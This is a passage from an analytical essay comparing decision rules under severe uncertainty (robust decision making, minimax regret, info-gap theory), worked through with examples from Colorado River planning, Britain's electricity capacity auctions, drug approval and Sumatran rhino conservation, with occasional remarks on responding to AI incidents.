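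The range of futures can also be wrong. When the study came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado River water supply to fall short of demand, study says* reported that environmental groups said the study overestimated population growth and therefore demand. Between 2027 and 2040, Lower Basin demand beyond the states' basic shares went unmet by more than the agreed limit in 43% to 100% of futures, depending on the projection of demand. But the conditions for a Lee Ferry deficit hardly depended on demand.

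The lowest simulated average was 10 million acre-feet a year. The 2021 white paper advised planning for a river of 10 to 12 million, at the bottom of the simulated range. A river that averages 11 million would probably have eight-year periods below 10 million, and in those conditions even portfolio A usually failed to prevent a deficit.

### The need for a model, and for time

RDM also requires a simulation that people trust. The federal government and the states had already used one for the Colorado in many policy studies, but it had a known flaw. To keep the model simple, its builders had moved the demand on small Upper Basin streams to the larger rivers. The model therefore underestimated shortages on those streams and exaggerated how much the portfolios would relieve them, since water that a city saves downstream doesn't reach a farm on a dry tributary.

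Defenders of RDM point out that a model can show where a plan fails without predicting the future accurately. This is true when the errors are in the inputs, because analysts can vary those. But all 23,508 futures shared the error about small streams, so running more of them would not have exposed it. Running two or three differently built models would be a better check. Where nobody can build even one credible model, as may be the case for advanced AI, the number of simulated futures is a poor measure of how well a plan has been tested.

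Finally, the method can be slow. The Colorado study took almost three years, which is too long for an official who has to respond to an incident within days. The computing can be quick, and analysts run many smaller RDM studies on a laptop, so most of that time probably went on agreeing about goals, collecting options and building scenarios. This work can be done before an incident. OpenAI's 30-minute rule can work that fast only because the company decided in advance what would count as a trigger.

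## Britain's electricity supply: minimax regret

Minimax regret selects a single plan without requiring probabilities, whereas robust decision making usually leaves officials with several to debate. Britain has used minimax regret since 2014, under the name *least worst regret*, to decide how much electricity generating capacity to pay for. Each year the transmission system operator, originally National Grid and now the National Energy System Operator (NESO), recommends a quantity to the government. Power stations and other suppliers then bid for contracts in two auctions, a large one four years before the winter the contracts cover and a smaller one the year before.

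Nobody knows four years ahead how cold the winter will be, how much demand will grow or which old power stations will close. If the government buys too little capacity, some customers may lose their supply. If it buys too much, everyone pays for power stations that stand idle. A response to an AI incident can also do too little or too much, but for electricity both errors have an official price.

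### The scenarios and the prices

National Grid's first capacity report, in 2014, covered the winter of 2018–19. Independent specialists check these reports for the government, and the Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2014) describes how National Grid worked out how much capacity to buy. National Grid started with four scenarios of its own (Gone Green, Low Carbon Life, Slow Progression and No Progression) and one from the government. It then varied the weather, the reliability of power stations and the flow through cables to neighbouring countries. This produced 31 cases, each with a different amount of capacity to buy. The panel suggested least worst regret as a way to choose among them.

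In the latest report, from May 2026, NESO recommends 41.4 gigawatts (GW) for the winter of 2030–31 and a top-up of 5.0 GW for 2027–28, according to the Panel of Technical Experts (2026).

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, takes the two prices the calculation needs from the 2015 report: £17,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers want but don't get, and £49,000 a year for each megawatt of new capacity. The panel points out that both prices are now more than ten years old.

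If the operator knew which scenario was coming, it could use these prices alone to decide how much capacity to buy. An extra megawatt that prevents a shortage for *h* hours a year saves £17,000 × *h*, so it is worth buying if *h* is above 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9 hours. Britain's legal reliability standard is almost the same, an average of 3 hours of shortage a year.

### A regret table

Let C(x, s) be the total cost of buying capacity x if scenario s occurs:

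C(x, s) = £17,000 × unserved energy + £49,000 × x,

with unserved energy in megawatt-hours and x in megawatts. The regret is the gap between this cost and the lowest cost that any available purchase y would have had in the same scenario:

R(x, s) = C(x, s) − min C(y, s).

Minimax regret selects the purchase whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest, whereas maximin selects the one whose highest cost is lowest.

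The table combines the official prices with invented shortages. The right purchase is 46 GW in the low scenario, 48 GW in the central one and 50 GW in the high one, and each leaves 5 gigawatt-hours a year unserved. Buying 2 GW too little triples the unserved energy, and buying 2 GW too much cuts it to about a third. In the high scenario, for example, 48 GW costs £2,352 million and leaves 15 gigawatt-hours unserved, valued at £255 million, for a total of £2,607 million. Costs are in millions of pounds a year, with regrets in brackets.

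| Purchase | Low scenario | Central scenario | High scenario | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 GW | 2,339 (0) | 2,509 (72) | 3,019 (484) | 3,019 | 484 |
| 48 GW | 2,381 (42) | 2,437 (0) | 2,607 (72) | 2,607 | 72 |
| 50 GW | 2,460 (121) | 2,479 (42) | 2,535 (0) | 2,535 | 121 |

Minimax regret selects 48 GW, because that option has the smallest maximum regret, £72 million. Maximin selects 50 GW, because the high scenario is the most expensive whatever the government buys, and 50 GW costs the least in that scenario.

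Maximin can also change its answer when the comparison between purchases hasn't changed. Suppose a recession adds £1 billion to every cost in the low scenario. That scenario is now the most expensive for every purchase, so maximin switches to 46 GW. The regrets stay the same, because each is the difference between two costs in the same scenario and the £1 billion cancels. This is a strong reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin.

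Regret compares the costs of different purchases in the same scenario, but official descriptions sometimes get this wrong. In 2014 the Panel of Technical Experts described regret as the difference between the best and the worst outcome. If this means the spread of one purchase's costs across scenarios, it is £226 million for 48 GW and £75 million for 50 GW, so the rule would favour 50 GW.

### How two scenarios can decide the result

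The central scenario in the table does not affect the answer, because the regret from buying 46 or 48 GW is largest in the high scenario and the regret from buying 50 GW is largest in the low one. Adding more scenarios between these two would not change the answer either.

Zachary proved that this holds whenever the decision is a single quantity and the cost curves are convex (shaped like a valley). On a plot of each scenario's regret against the quantity bought, each curve touches zero at the best quantity for that scenario and rises on both sides. The largest regret at any quantity is the height of the highest curve there. That height is usually lowest where a falling curve (the risk of having bought too little) crosses a rising one (the waste of having bought too much). The other curves don't matter as long as they pass below the crossing point. Anderson (2022), in *Energy system planning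 using minimax regret*, extends the result to n quantities, for which n + 1 scenarios are enough to determine the answer.

The scenarios at the edge of the list therefore need the most care, and they tend to be the least likely. Suppose someone adds a very high scenario, in which the right purchase would be 52 GW. Buying 48 GW would then have a regret of £484 million, so the minimax regret choice becomes 50 GW, which costs another £98 million a year. If the original three scenarios are equally likely, minimising the average cost would justify that switch only if the new scenario had a probability of at least about 4%. The minimax regret choice is 50 GW even if that probability is one in a million.

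Zachary reworked the 2015 report, which had 19 scenarios, and got 47.8 GW as the capacity to buy. Two of the scenarios determined this result, both minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter. A planner would have bought the same amount by assigning a probability of 68% to the low-demand scenario, 32% to the cold-winter scenario and zero to the other 17.

The result was reasonable, even though those probabilities look absurd. Giving all 19 scenarios equal probability leads to 48.0 GW, which differs from the minimax regret result by 0.2 GW. That is about £10 million a year in a purchase worth more than £2 billion. Zachary attributes the small gap partly to the fairly even spacing of the scenarios. The critique is about what can happen when the list of scenarios is badly chosen, and the 2015 list was good enough to avoid the problem.

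Two years later the choice of extremes mattered more. National Grid recommended buying 6.3 GW in an auction one year ahead, and its worst case assumed that 2.8 GW of contracted capacity would never appear. The Panel of Technical Experts' *PTE Report 2017* (2017) considered that excessive and calculated that lowering the maximum by 0.4 GW, to 2.4 GW, would have reduced the recommended purchase by the same amount, to 5.9 GW.

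### How an unwanted option can change the result

Zachary's other objection is that the choice between two plans can depend on a third plan that the rule rejects. Kvekvetsia (2024) gives figures that make this easy to check. Three plans for meeting demand have the following total costs:

| Plan | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Largest regret if only plans 2 and 3 exist | Largest regret with all three |
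|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 54 | 76 | – | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 44 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 31 | 34 | 36 | 7 | 10 |

If plans 2 and 3 are the only options, minimax regret selects plan 3. Adding plan 1 changes the choice to plan 2, even though plan 1 has by far the largest regret and would be ruinous if demand were high.

Plan 1 has this effect because it is the cheapest plan if demand is low. It lowers the best possible cost in that scenario from 24 to 21, which adds 3 to the regret of plans 2 and 3. Plan 3's regret was already largest under low demand, so its largest regret rises from 7 to 10. Plan 2's largest regret comes from high demand and stays at 8.

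Ranking the plans by expected cost avoids this problem. Kvekvetsia gives medium demand a probability of 80% and the other two demand levels 10% each, which makes the expected costs of plans 1, 2 and 3 52.9, 35.6 and 33.9 respectively. Plan 3 has the lowest expected cost whether or not plan 1 is an option.

Plans 2 and 3 deliver exactly the same results whether or not plan 1 is available. Regret does describe the fear of blame well, since a critic could later ask why the planner hadn't chosen plan 1. Anderson says that people often seem to worry about how bad a decision will look once a better choice becomes obvious.

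The flaw also allows manipulation. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, a note written for NESO, warn that an interested party can generally make any decision win by adding another option with carefully chosen costs. Anderson shows that a regret-based rule can avoid the problem only if it is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities.

Minimax regret can also lead a planner to abandon an earlier plan. Suppose a planner with all three options chooses plan 2, and the offer behind plan 1 expires the next day. The planner never intended to accept that offer, but minimax regret now selects plan 3. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) cites a proof that essentially every non-Bayesian rule has some inconsistency of this kind over time. This matters for plans with triggers, which are useful only if officials still want to follow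 them when the trigger is met.

### Replies and changes in practice

The main argument against the critics is that probabilities have problems too. By 2017 Wilson and Zachary had studied fully probabilistic methods for National Grid, and they conceded that these would take much more work and make the analysis harder to follow. The choice of probabilities would also be as subjective as the choice of extreme scenarios. They suggested a hybrid, with least worst regret for the main scenarios and probabilities for plausible but very unlikely events. National Grid tried it and found it would hardly change the purchase, because the low probabilities largely offset the high costs.

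The Panel of Technical Experts thought this trial didn't address the main distortion, which came from extremes already on the list. In its own test in 2016, the panel had found that giving those extremes less weight could change the result substantially. It had also objected to treating all the variants as equally likely in the same 2014 report in which it suggested the rule.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, write that planners who use minimax regret avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities but make a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Anderson proposes stating only the probabilities that people can agree on. For the 2015 data, Anderson assumed that each variant was at least a tenth as likely as its parent scenario, and no more likely. This lowered the purchase from 47.79 to 47.65 GW, which would save about £7 million a year.

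NESO has since moved towards using probabilities. It now models demand and non-delivery by contracted suppliers as statistical distributions, so the regret calculation has fewer separate scenarios. In 2025 it added a "risk premium" to the result for the first time, according to the Panel of Technical Experts (2025). The 5.0 GW top-up recommended in 2026 includes a 0.4 GW premium, which the Panel calls an ad hoc adjustment to keep supply as reliable as in earlier years.

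The premium is good evidence for Zachary's critique. When the list of scenarios became shorter, the rule no longer gave the level of safety that officials were used to, so they added the premium by hand. The people who wrote the list, rather than the rule, had always determined how cautious Britain should be, probably without intending to.

The margin of caution was also large. The 2024 recommendation for the auction one year ahead implied about 0.1 hours of shortage a year in the central forecast, against a standard of 3 hours, and the Panel of Technical Experts (2024) warned that critics might call it increasingly risk averse. At £49,000 per megawatt, buying capacity until only 0.1 hours of shortage remain makes sense if avoiding each megawatt-hour of shortage is worth £490,000, almost 29 times the official value. This comparison overstates the waste if the central forecast is too optimistic.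 But the operator has a reason to err towards buying too much, because it would share the blame for a blackout and pays nothing for surplus power stations.

NESO has also used least worst regret to decide which transmission lines to build. *CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), a report NESO commissioned on the subject, recommends *robust Bayesian analysis* instead. Planners give each scenario a probability, calculate expected costs, then vary the probabilities and look for a decision whose expected cost stays lowest or close to it. In the first table, for instance, one expert might give the low, central and high scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another might give them 10%, 30% and 60%. Buying 48 GW is best under the first expert's probabilities and only about £23 million a year worse than buying 50 GW under the second's, so both experts could accept it.

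Palmer and colleagues scored four methods against NESO's requirements, and robust Bayesian analysis came first, with least worst regret second. The University of Edinburgh's independent check, by Dent, Wilson and Zachary, reached the same conclusion, but two of the three had already criticised least worst regret in print. Their note calls Bayesian analysis in principle the only scientifically rational approach, citing a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. The theorem shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had probabilities. It doesn't supply those probabilities or resolve disagreements about them.

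### Manski's case for minimax regret

Charles Manski, the economist who wrote about inductive risk in medicine, defends minimax regret for cases in which the data can't settle which policy is better. A drug trial, for example, may have been too short, or may have measured a chemical in the blood instead of survival. Enrolling more patients doesn't solve this, because even an exact measurement of the wrong outcome, or over too short a period, leaves a range of possible effects.

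Suppose 60% of patients survive with the existing treatment, and the evidence shows only that a new one would save between 40% and 90%. Maximin keeps everyone on the existing treatment because the new one might save only 40%, and it would do so even if the new one might also save everyone. A Bayesian has to say how likely each value in the range is, and Manski doubts that anyone has a credible basis for doing so. Minimax regret takes both possible errors into account. Giving everyone the new treatment could lead to 20 avoidable deaths per 100 patients, and giving it to nobody could lead to 30.

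If doctors can divide the patients, they can do better than either. Let d be the share who get the new treatment. The largest regret is 20d if the treatment is bad and 30(1 − d) if it is good. The two are equal at d = 60%, where the largest regret is 12 lives per 100. In general,

d = G / (G + L),

where G is the most that the new treatment could gain over the old one and L is the most that it could lose.

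Dividing the patients between treatments works like spreading money over several investments. If doctors divide them at random, they can also learn by comparing the results. One objection is that similar patients get different treatments, and some will turn out to have had the worse one. Manski answers that everyone has the same chance of getting the better treatment beforehand, as in any randomised trial. That may not satisfy a patient who would rather choose.

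Manski has applied the idea to drug approval. Regulators normally keep a drug off the market during its trials and then approve or reject it. Under Manski's adaptive scheme, trials would run long enough to measure the outcomes patients care about. Meanwhile, the regulator would let the company sell a limited quantity for a limited time and adjust the limit as evidence came in. In the example, the limit starts at 60% of patients. If later data narrow the range of survival rates to 55% to 85%, G is 25 and L is 5, so the limit rises to 83%. Once even the lowest credible survival rate is above 60%, every patient can have the drug.

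Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations resembles a partial approval, but the formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the share of people treated. That assumption fits a drug, which harms only the patients who take it, but a single stolen copy of a dangerous model could harm people everywhere. Limited access to an AI model is therefore a weaker hedge than partial approval of a drug, unless the main danger comes from large numbers of ordinary users.

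### Rules that ignore evidence

A rule for acting on uncertain evidence should at least use the evidence, but maximin sometimes doesn't. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies choices between policies when data only narrow the range of possible effects. In the problems it considers, ignoring all the data is optimal under maximin.

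A simple case shows why. A regulator can approve or refuse an AI system. Approval gains 10 units if the system is safe and loses 10 if it is dangerous, while refusal leaves things as they are. A test of whether the system is safe gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The table gives the average result of each policy.

| Policy | System is safe | System is dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
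|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if it passes the test | 9.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always approve | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

Maximin selects permanent refusal because any use of the test carries some chance of approving a dangerous system, even if the test errs only once in a million times. Minimax regret selects the test. But maximin's choice depends on refusal being harmless. If refusing a safe system caused a loss of 5 units, because people went without something they needed, the worst result of permanent refusal would be −5, and maximin would also select the test.

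Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye find that when the data are consistent with a wide enough range of effects, every policy that minimises the largest regret sometimes makes its recommendation at random. Randomising takes the place of Manski's division of the population when a decision can't be divided. Officials would find it hard to explain to the public that they had decided at random whether to halt an AI system.

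### Warnings of unknown reliability

The regulator in the last example knew how often the test was wrong, but after an AI incident people usually disagree about how reliable the evidence is. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) derives how someone who wants to minimise regret should update on a signal of unknown reliability, and what they lose by being that cautious. The simplest case, a choice between acting and not acting, takes only a few lines to derive.

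In the notation of the threshold formula, the expected gain from acting is g(p) = pB − (1 − p)C. Suppose a warning leaves p, the probability of danger, somewhere between p₁ and p₂, depending on how reliable the warning is, and that the threshold for acting, p*, is between them. Acting could lose as much as −g(p₁), and not acting could forgo as much as g(p₂). Since g is a straight line, acting has the smaller largest regret when

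(p₁ + p₂) / 2 > p*.

So the decision-maker should act as if the probability of danger were at the midpoint of the range.

A measure with B = 4 and C = 1 is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 20%. The prior is 10%, and the warning's likelihood ratio could be anything from 1 (worthless) to 9, so the posterior is between 10% and 50%. Minimax regret supports acting because the midpoint of that range, 30%, is above the 20% threshold. Acting loses 0.5 units on average if the warning was worthless, whereas not acting forgoes 1.5 units on average if the likelihood ratio was 9.

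If the measure can be applied in part, applying it at three quarters of full strength minimizes the largest possible regret, at 0.375 units. This partial measure gains 1.125 units if the warning is reliable, a quarter less than the 1.5 units gained at full strength. If the warning is worthless, it loses 0.375 units that taking no measure would have avoided.

The range of reliability can be manipulated in the same way as the list of electricity scenarios. If someone persuades the decision-maker that the likelihood ratio might be as high as 81, the top of the probability range rises to 90% and its midpoint to 50%. That would justify far more burdensome measures, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

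## The Sumatran rhinoceros: info-gap theory

Minimax regret requires a list of scenarios, and whoever chooses the extreme ones can largely decide the result. Info-gap theory needs no extreme scenarios and ranks actions by how much error in a best estimate they can tolerate. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim introduced it in a 2001 book, and it soon attracted users in conservation biology, where managers often have to choose before they have much data.

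The Sumatran rhinoceros is a good test case because one group of researchers used expected value to analyse how to save it, and another group later used info-gap theory.

### The choice in 1987

In the mid-1980s, the remaining Sumatran rhinos lived in small, scattered groups in Southeast Asia. Poachers hunted them, and logging and planned dams threatened their forests. In *Managing critically endangered species*, Maguire, Seal and Brussard (1987) estimated the probability that no breeding pairs would remain after 30 years under current management and under six alternatives.

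| Option | Main assumption | Probability of extinction | Extra cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive breeding | 80% chance of success | 19% | 3.69 |
| Enlarge an existing reserve | 70% chance that it stays protected | 53% | 1.08 |
| Fence and manage an area | 20% chance of a disease outbreak | 55% | 0.60 |
| New reserve | 40% chance that it stays protected | 69% | 1.80 |
| More control of poaching | 20% chance of stronger government support | 84% | 3.05 |
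| Current management | 10% chance of an epidemic | 86% | 0 |
| Translocation (moving rhinos between groups) | 10% chance of success | 93% | 1.01 |

For captive breeding, they assumed no risk of extinction if the programme succeeded and a 95% risk if it failed, because capture would have removed animals from the wild. The overall risk was therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, by far the lowest.

These subjective estimates combined the opinions of rhino biologists and managers. The 80% figure was based on experience with other rhino species and on political support for the programme. One captive female also encouraged biologists, because she was so calm that they expected no trouble breeding her if she had a mate. Only two Sumatran rhinos were in captivity at the time.

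Maguire and colleagues knew that the numbers were uncertain, so they tried others. With a 50% chance of success, captive breeding still had a lower risk of extinction (48%) than any alternative. It remains the best option by this measure as long as its chance of success is above about 44%.

### The three parts of an info-gap analysis

In *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) revisited the problem with three of the options and four possible causes of extinction. Their figures are illustrative and only loosely based on the 1987 analysis. The last three columns give the chance that the rhinos survive for 30 years.

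| Cause of decline | Probability of this cause | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 10% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Loss of habitat | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Demographic accidents | 50% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Disease | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected chance of survival | | 9.5% | 14% | 19.5% |

Demographic accidents are chance deaths and failures to breed, which can wipe out a very small group. On these estimates captive breeding again comes first, as it did in 1987. An info-gap analysis has three parts:

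- **A best estimate.** Here it is the table above, together with the rule for calculating the expected chance of survival.
- **A family of sets that widen around the estimate.** At a horizon of uncertainty *h*, every number in the table may be wrong by up to a fraction *h* of itself. If *h* is 0.2, the 50% probability of demographic accidents could be anything from 40% to 60%, although the four probabilities must still add up to 100%. The analyst sets no upper limit on *h*, because nobody knows how wrong the estimates are.
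- **A minimum acceptable result, *r*.** A manager might require at least a 12% chance of survival.

The *robustness* of an action *a* is the largest horizon at which even the worst case is still acceptable:

robustness(a, r) = the largest h for which the lowest expected result of a within h is at least r.

### Calculating the robustness of two options

The worst case within a horizon *h* has two parts. Every chance of survival falls by the fraction *h*, which multiplies the result by 1 − h. The probabilities also shift towards the cause against which the option works worst. For both captive breeding and the new reserve, that cause is demographic accidents. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5(1 + h), and the other three probabilities fall by the fraction *h*. The lowest expected chance of survival with captive breeding is then

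(1 − h) × [0.19(1 − h) + 0.005(1 + h)] = (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h),

and for the new reserve it is

(1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h).

If every number could be wrong by 20%, captive breeding would still give at least a 12.6% chance of survival, and the reserve at least 10.4%. Setting each expression equal to the requirement and solving for *h* gives the robustness. The table includes translocation, calculated the same way.

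| Required chance of survival | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.13 | fails | fails |
| 12% | 0.22 | 0.11 | fails |
| 7% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 3% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

"Fails" means that the option misses the requirement even if the best estimate is exactly right.

### Where the rankings part

A manager who requires a 12% chance of survival should choose captive breeding, which tolerates errors of 22%, twice as large as the reserve tolerates. The ranking changes at a requirement of about 7.1%, where both options tolerate errors of 41%, so a manager who would settle for 5% should choose the reserve.

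Captive breeding has the higher expected benefit under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case expected benefit falls faster as larger errors in those estimates are allowed for. Nearly half of its expected benefit comes from the case in which poaching is the problem, which has a probability of only 10%, and it achieves almost nothing against the most probable cause. The reserve is about equally ineffective against every cause, so errors in the probabilities affect it less.

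Regan and colleagues reported that the ranking changes at a much smaller error, about 15%, and concluded that the reserve was preferable over most of the range of uncertainty. Their published table and formulas don't give that result. With errors of 15%, captive breeding still offers at least a 14.2% chance of survival, compared with at least 11.3% for the reserve. The ranking does reverse at larger errors, but this matters only to someone who would accept less than about a 7% chance of saving the species.

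They also argue that decisions based on the highest expected value are maximally vulnerable to uncertainty. The predicted 19.5% chance of survival does have zero robustness, because any unfavourable error lowers it. But the decision to use captive breeding isn't maximally vulnerable, since it is the most robust option for every required chance of survival from 7.1% up to 19.5%.

The change in the estimates mattered more than the change of method. The 1987 figures imply an 81% chance of survival with captive breeding, four times the 2005 figure. At horizon h, the same info-gap calculation with the 1987 figures gives a lowest chance of survival of (1 − h)(0.81 − 0.19h) for captive breeding and (1 − h)(0.471 − 0.159h) for the enlarged reserve, the next best option. The value for captive breeding is higher at every horizon below 1. If Maguire and colleagues had used info-gap theory in this form,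 they would still have recommended captive breeding.

### Favourable surprises

Errors in the estimates can also be favourable. Info-gap theory measures this potential with *opportuneness*, the smallest horizon at which a result much better than expected becomes possible. A low value is good because it means a small favourable error would be enough. Suppose the manager hopes for a 25% chance of survival. Captive breeding could reach it if the estimates were wrong by about 14%, and the new reserve only if they were wrong by about 51%. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between options that are about equally robust. If the manager required a 7% chance of survival, it would favour captive breeding.

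### What happened to the captive breeding programme

Conservationists captured rhinos for breeding. Regan and colleagues reported in 2005 that the programme had failed to increase the population and that the captures had substantially harmed at least some wild groups.

The programme's failure does little to show that expected value gave the wrong answer and info-gap theory the right one. Maguire and colleagues had given the programme a 20% chance of failure, and events with a 20% chance are common. If a sceptic had put the chance at 70%, the failure would have been 3.5 times as likely on the sceptic's estimate as on theirs, which is modest evidence that they were too optimistic. It is hardly evidence about expected value as a method, because the sceptic could have used the same method with a different number. Nor can anyone find out whether the rhinos would have done better if a new reserve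 had been created in the 1980s.

Regan and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure. The analysis may have left out relevant threats, treated overlapping threats as separate or ignored the fact that threats change. The probabilities and values may have been wrong, or they may have been right and the failure was bad luck. Info-gap theory, as they used it, deals only with errors in the probabilities and values. They also chose their own numbers after the programme had failed, so hindsight could easily have made captive breeding look worse.

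Captive breeding still has supporters. Payne (2025) urges the Indonesian government to support capturing the last wild Sumatran rhinos and breeding them in managed facilities, using assisted reproduction. Such support doesn't show that the 1987 estimate was right, because a plan can become the best option just because the alternatives have got worse.

### Robustness near a poor estimate

The fiercest critic of info-gap theory is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, who began a campaign in late 2006 to stop its spread in Australia. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, part of that campaign, calls it a "voodoo decision theory". Sniedovich's web page *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) shows how far the method had spread by quoting a 2006 recommendation that planners of nature reserves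 use it as standard practice.

*The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) makes the main objection to info-gap theory. The theory is meant for severe uncertainty, when the best estimate may be little better than a guess. Yet the analysis works outwards from that estimate and stops at the first failure. Outcomes further away don't affect the ranking of options, even if the true value probably lies there.

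Info-gap theory can favor an action that fails over most of the possible range. Suppose an unknown quantity could be anything from 0 to 100, and the best estimate is 50. Action A gives an acceptable result if the true value is between 38 and 62. Action B gives one unless the value is between 40 and 42. Info-gap theory ranks A first because its nearest failure is 12 units from the estimate, compared with 8 for B. But A works in only 24% of the range, while B works in 98%.

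Sniedovich's own example is an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the investor's best estimates of the returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an equal split, and the robustness nearly doubles. But an investor who is only guessing has no reason to trust one pair of estimates more than the other, so the higher robustness should not make the investor feel safer.

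Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets around the estimate keep widening, usually without limit. This reply is weak, because the calculation for each action stops where the action first fails, and nothing beyond that point affects the result.

Ben-Haim's later reply in the 2012 article is better. Any analyst has to start from some model, and it is useful to know how much error a decision can tolerate. The more error it tolerates, the further from the estimate the analyst can be confident in it. This is a good reason to calculate the robustness of one action, but it doesn't justify ranking A above B.

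Info-gap theory also leaves open how much robustness is enough, which Ben-Haim accepts is a value judgment. The FAA's decision to keep the Boeing 737 MAX flying after the first crash shows how hard that judgment can be. On the earlier cost figures, the decision could tolerate even an eighteenfold error in the assumed share of crews that would fail to recover, but the crash had made a fiftyfold error believable. An analyst can't tell whether a decision is robust enough without some idea of how wrong the estimate is likely to be, which is close to the probability that the theory was meant to do without.

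So Sniedovich is right about severe uncertainty in the strict sense, when the estimate carries almost no information. Sniedovich also accepts that solid data or experience can justify an estimate, but doesn't count such cases as severe uncertainty. Many real decisions fall in between, with an estimate that is poor but better than a guess, and a robustness calculation can still help with those.

### The dispute over maximin

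Sniedovich's second objection is that info-gap theory is a form of maximin, the worst-case rule. In the proof, the decision-maker chooses both an action and a horizon *h*, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst values within that horizon. The decision-maker scores *h* if the result is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The best score the decision-maker can guarantee is the largest horizon at which the opponent cannot cause a failure, which is the robustness of the most robust action.

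Ben-Haim answers that maximin and info-gap theory can lead to different decisions, as they do with the rhino figures. Suppose a manager believes that the estimates could be wrong by up to 50% and requires a 12% chance of survival. The worst case is then a 5.1% chance with captive breeding and 5.8% with the reserve, so the manager would choose the reserve under maximin. Neither option is certain to reach 12%, but captive breeding can reach it despite larger errors than the reserve can, so the manager would choose captive breeding under info-gap theory.

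Both of them are right, because Sniedovich applies maximin to a score that depends on the horizon, while Ben-Haim applies it directly to the rhinos' chance of survival. Ben-Haim concedes that maximin can always describe an info-gap choice if one assumes a suitable horizon. In practice, ordinary maximin requires the manager to supply a limit on the error, and info-gap theory requires a minimum acceptable result. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* defends using info-gap theory for tuberculosis on the ground that health officials often know which results they would accept but cannot describe a worst case.

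Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, adds that the robustness function is a reinvention of the "radius of stability", a measure mathematicians have used since about 1960. This affects who gets credit, but the method can still be useful. Knowing the history helps in practice mainly because people familiar with the older measure are less likely to mistake stability near an estimate for safety everywhere.

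### Does more robust mean more likely to succeed?

If robustness always rose with the probability of success, most of the dispute wouldn't matter, since managers could choose the option most likely to succeed without estimating any probabilities. Ben-Haim has proved that robustness does rise this way under certain conditions. In the simplest case, one of two options has a certain result. If that result is acceptable, the option succeeds with probability 1, and the other can't do better. If it is unacceptable, the option is sure to fail, and the other can't do worse. Either way, the manager can choose correctly without knowing how uncertain the other option is.

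Ben-Haim says the link holds in many situations but not in all. Actions A and B are a counterexample, because A is more robust but B is about four times as likely to succeed if every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

A 20% error may not be equally likely in the figures for captive breeding and for a reserve. With a requirement of 12%, captive breeding tolerates twice as much error as the reserve, but hardly anyone had tried to breed this species. If the estimates for captive breeding tend to be more than twice as wrong as those for the reserve, the reserve may be the safer choice.

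Even the size of a single error depends on how the analyst measures it. In the 1987 analysis, captive breeding stops being the best option when its chance of success falls from 80% to 44%. The chance of success has then fallen by about 45%, while the chance of failure has risen by about 178%. Under the rhino study's error model, the chance of failure could rise only from 20% to 40% even at a horizon of 1, so captive breeding stayed ahead throughout. An analyst who preferred another option could have reached a different result by measuring the errors differently.

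In *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) review ecological studies and raise four concerns: this arbitrary choice of error model, the sensitivity to the first estimate, the local analysis, and the ad hoc way users bring in judgments about what is plausible. They advise ecologists not to make info-gap theory their default method.

### Errors in the model itself

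Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists used the method almost entirely for errors in the numbers and ignored errors in the model's structure. Ben-Haim (2023), in *Managing Uncertainty in Decision Making for Conservation Biology*, largely agrees and uses the example of an endangered plant to show how to let the shape of a relationship vary as well.

The rhino analyses contain two structural errors. Regan and colleagues assumed that only one of four causes threatened the population, although they thought all four probably did. Widening *h* doesn't correct this, because every set in the family depends on the same assumption. Maguire and colleagues had estimated a 99% risk of extinction in Sabah, 95% in Indonesia and 90% in West Malaysia, and multiplied the three to get about 85% for the species. That is correct only if the populations die out independently. If the same causes threaten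 all three, the risk for the species could be as high as 90%.

McCarthy's *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* reviews both probabilistic methods and methods that don't use probabilities, such as maximin and minimax regret. McCarthy concludes that methods of the second kind can help when probabilities are missing, but that no method protects a manager from factors nobody thought to include.

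### Uses that survive the criticism

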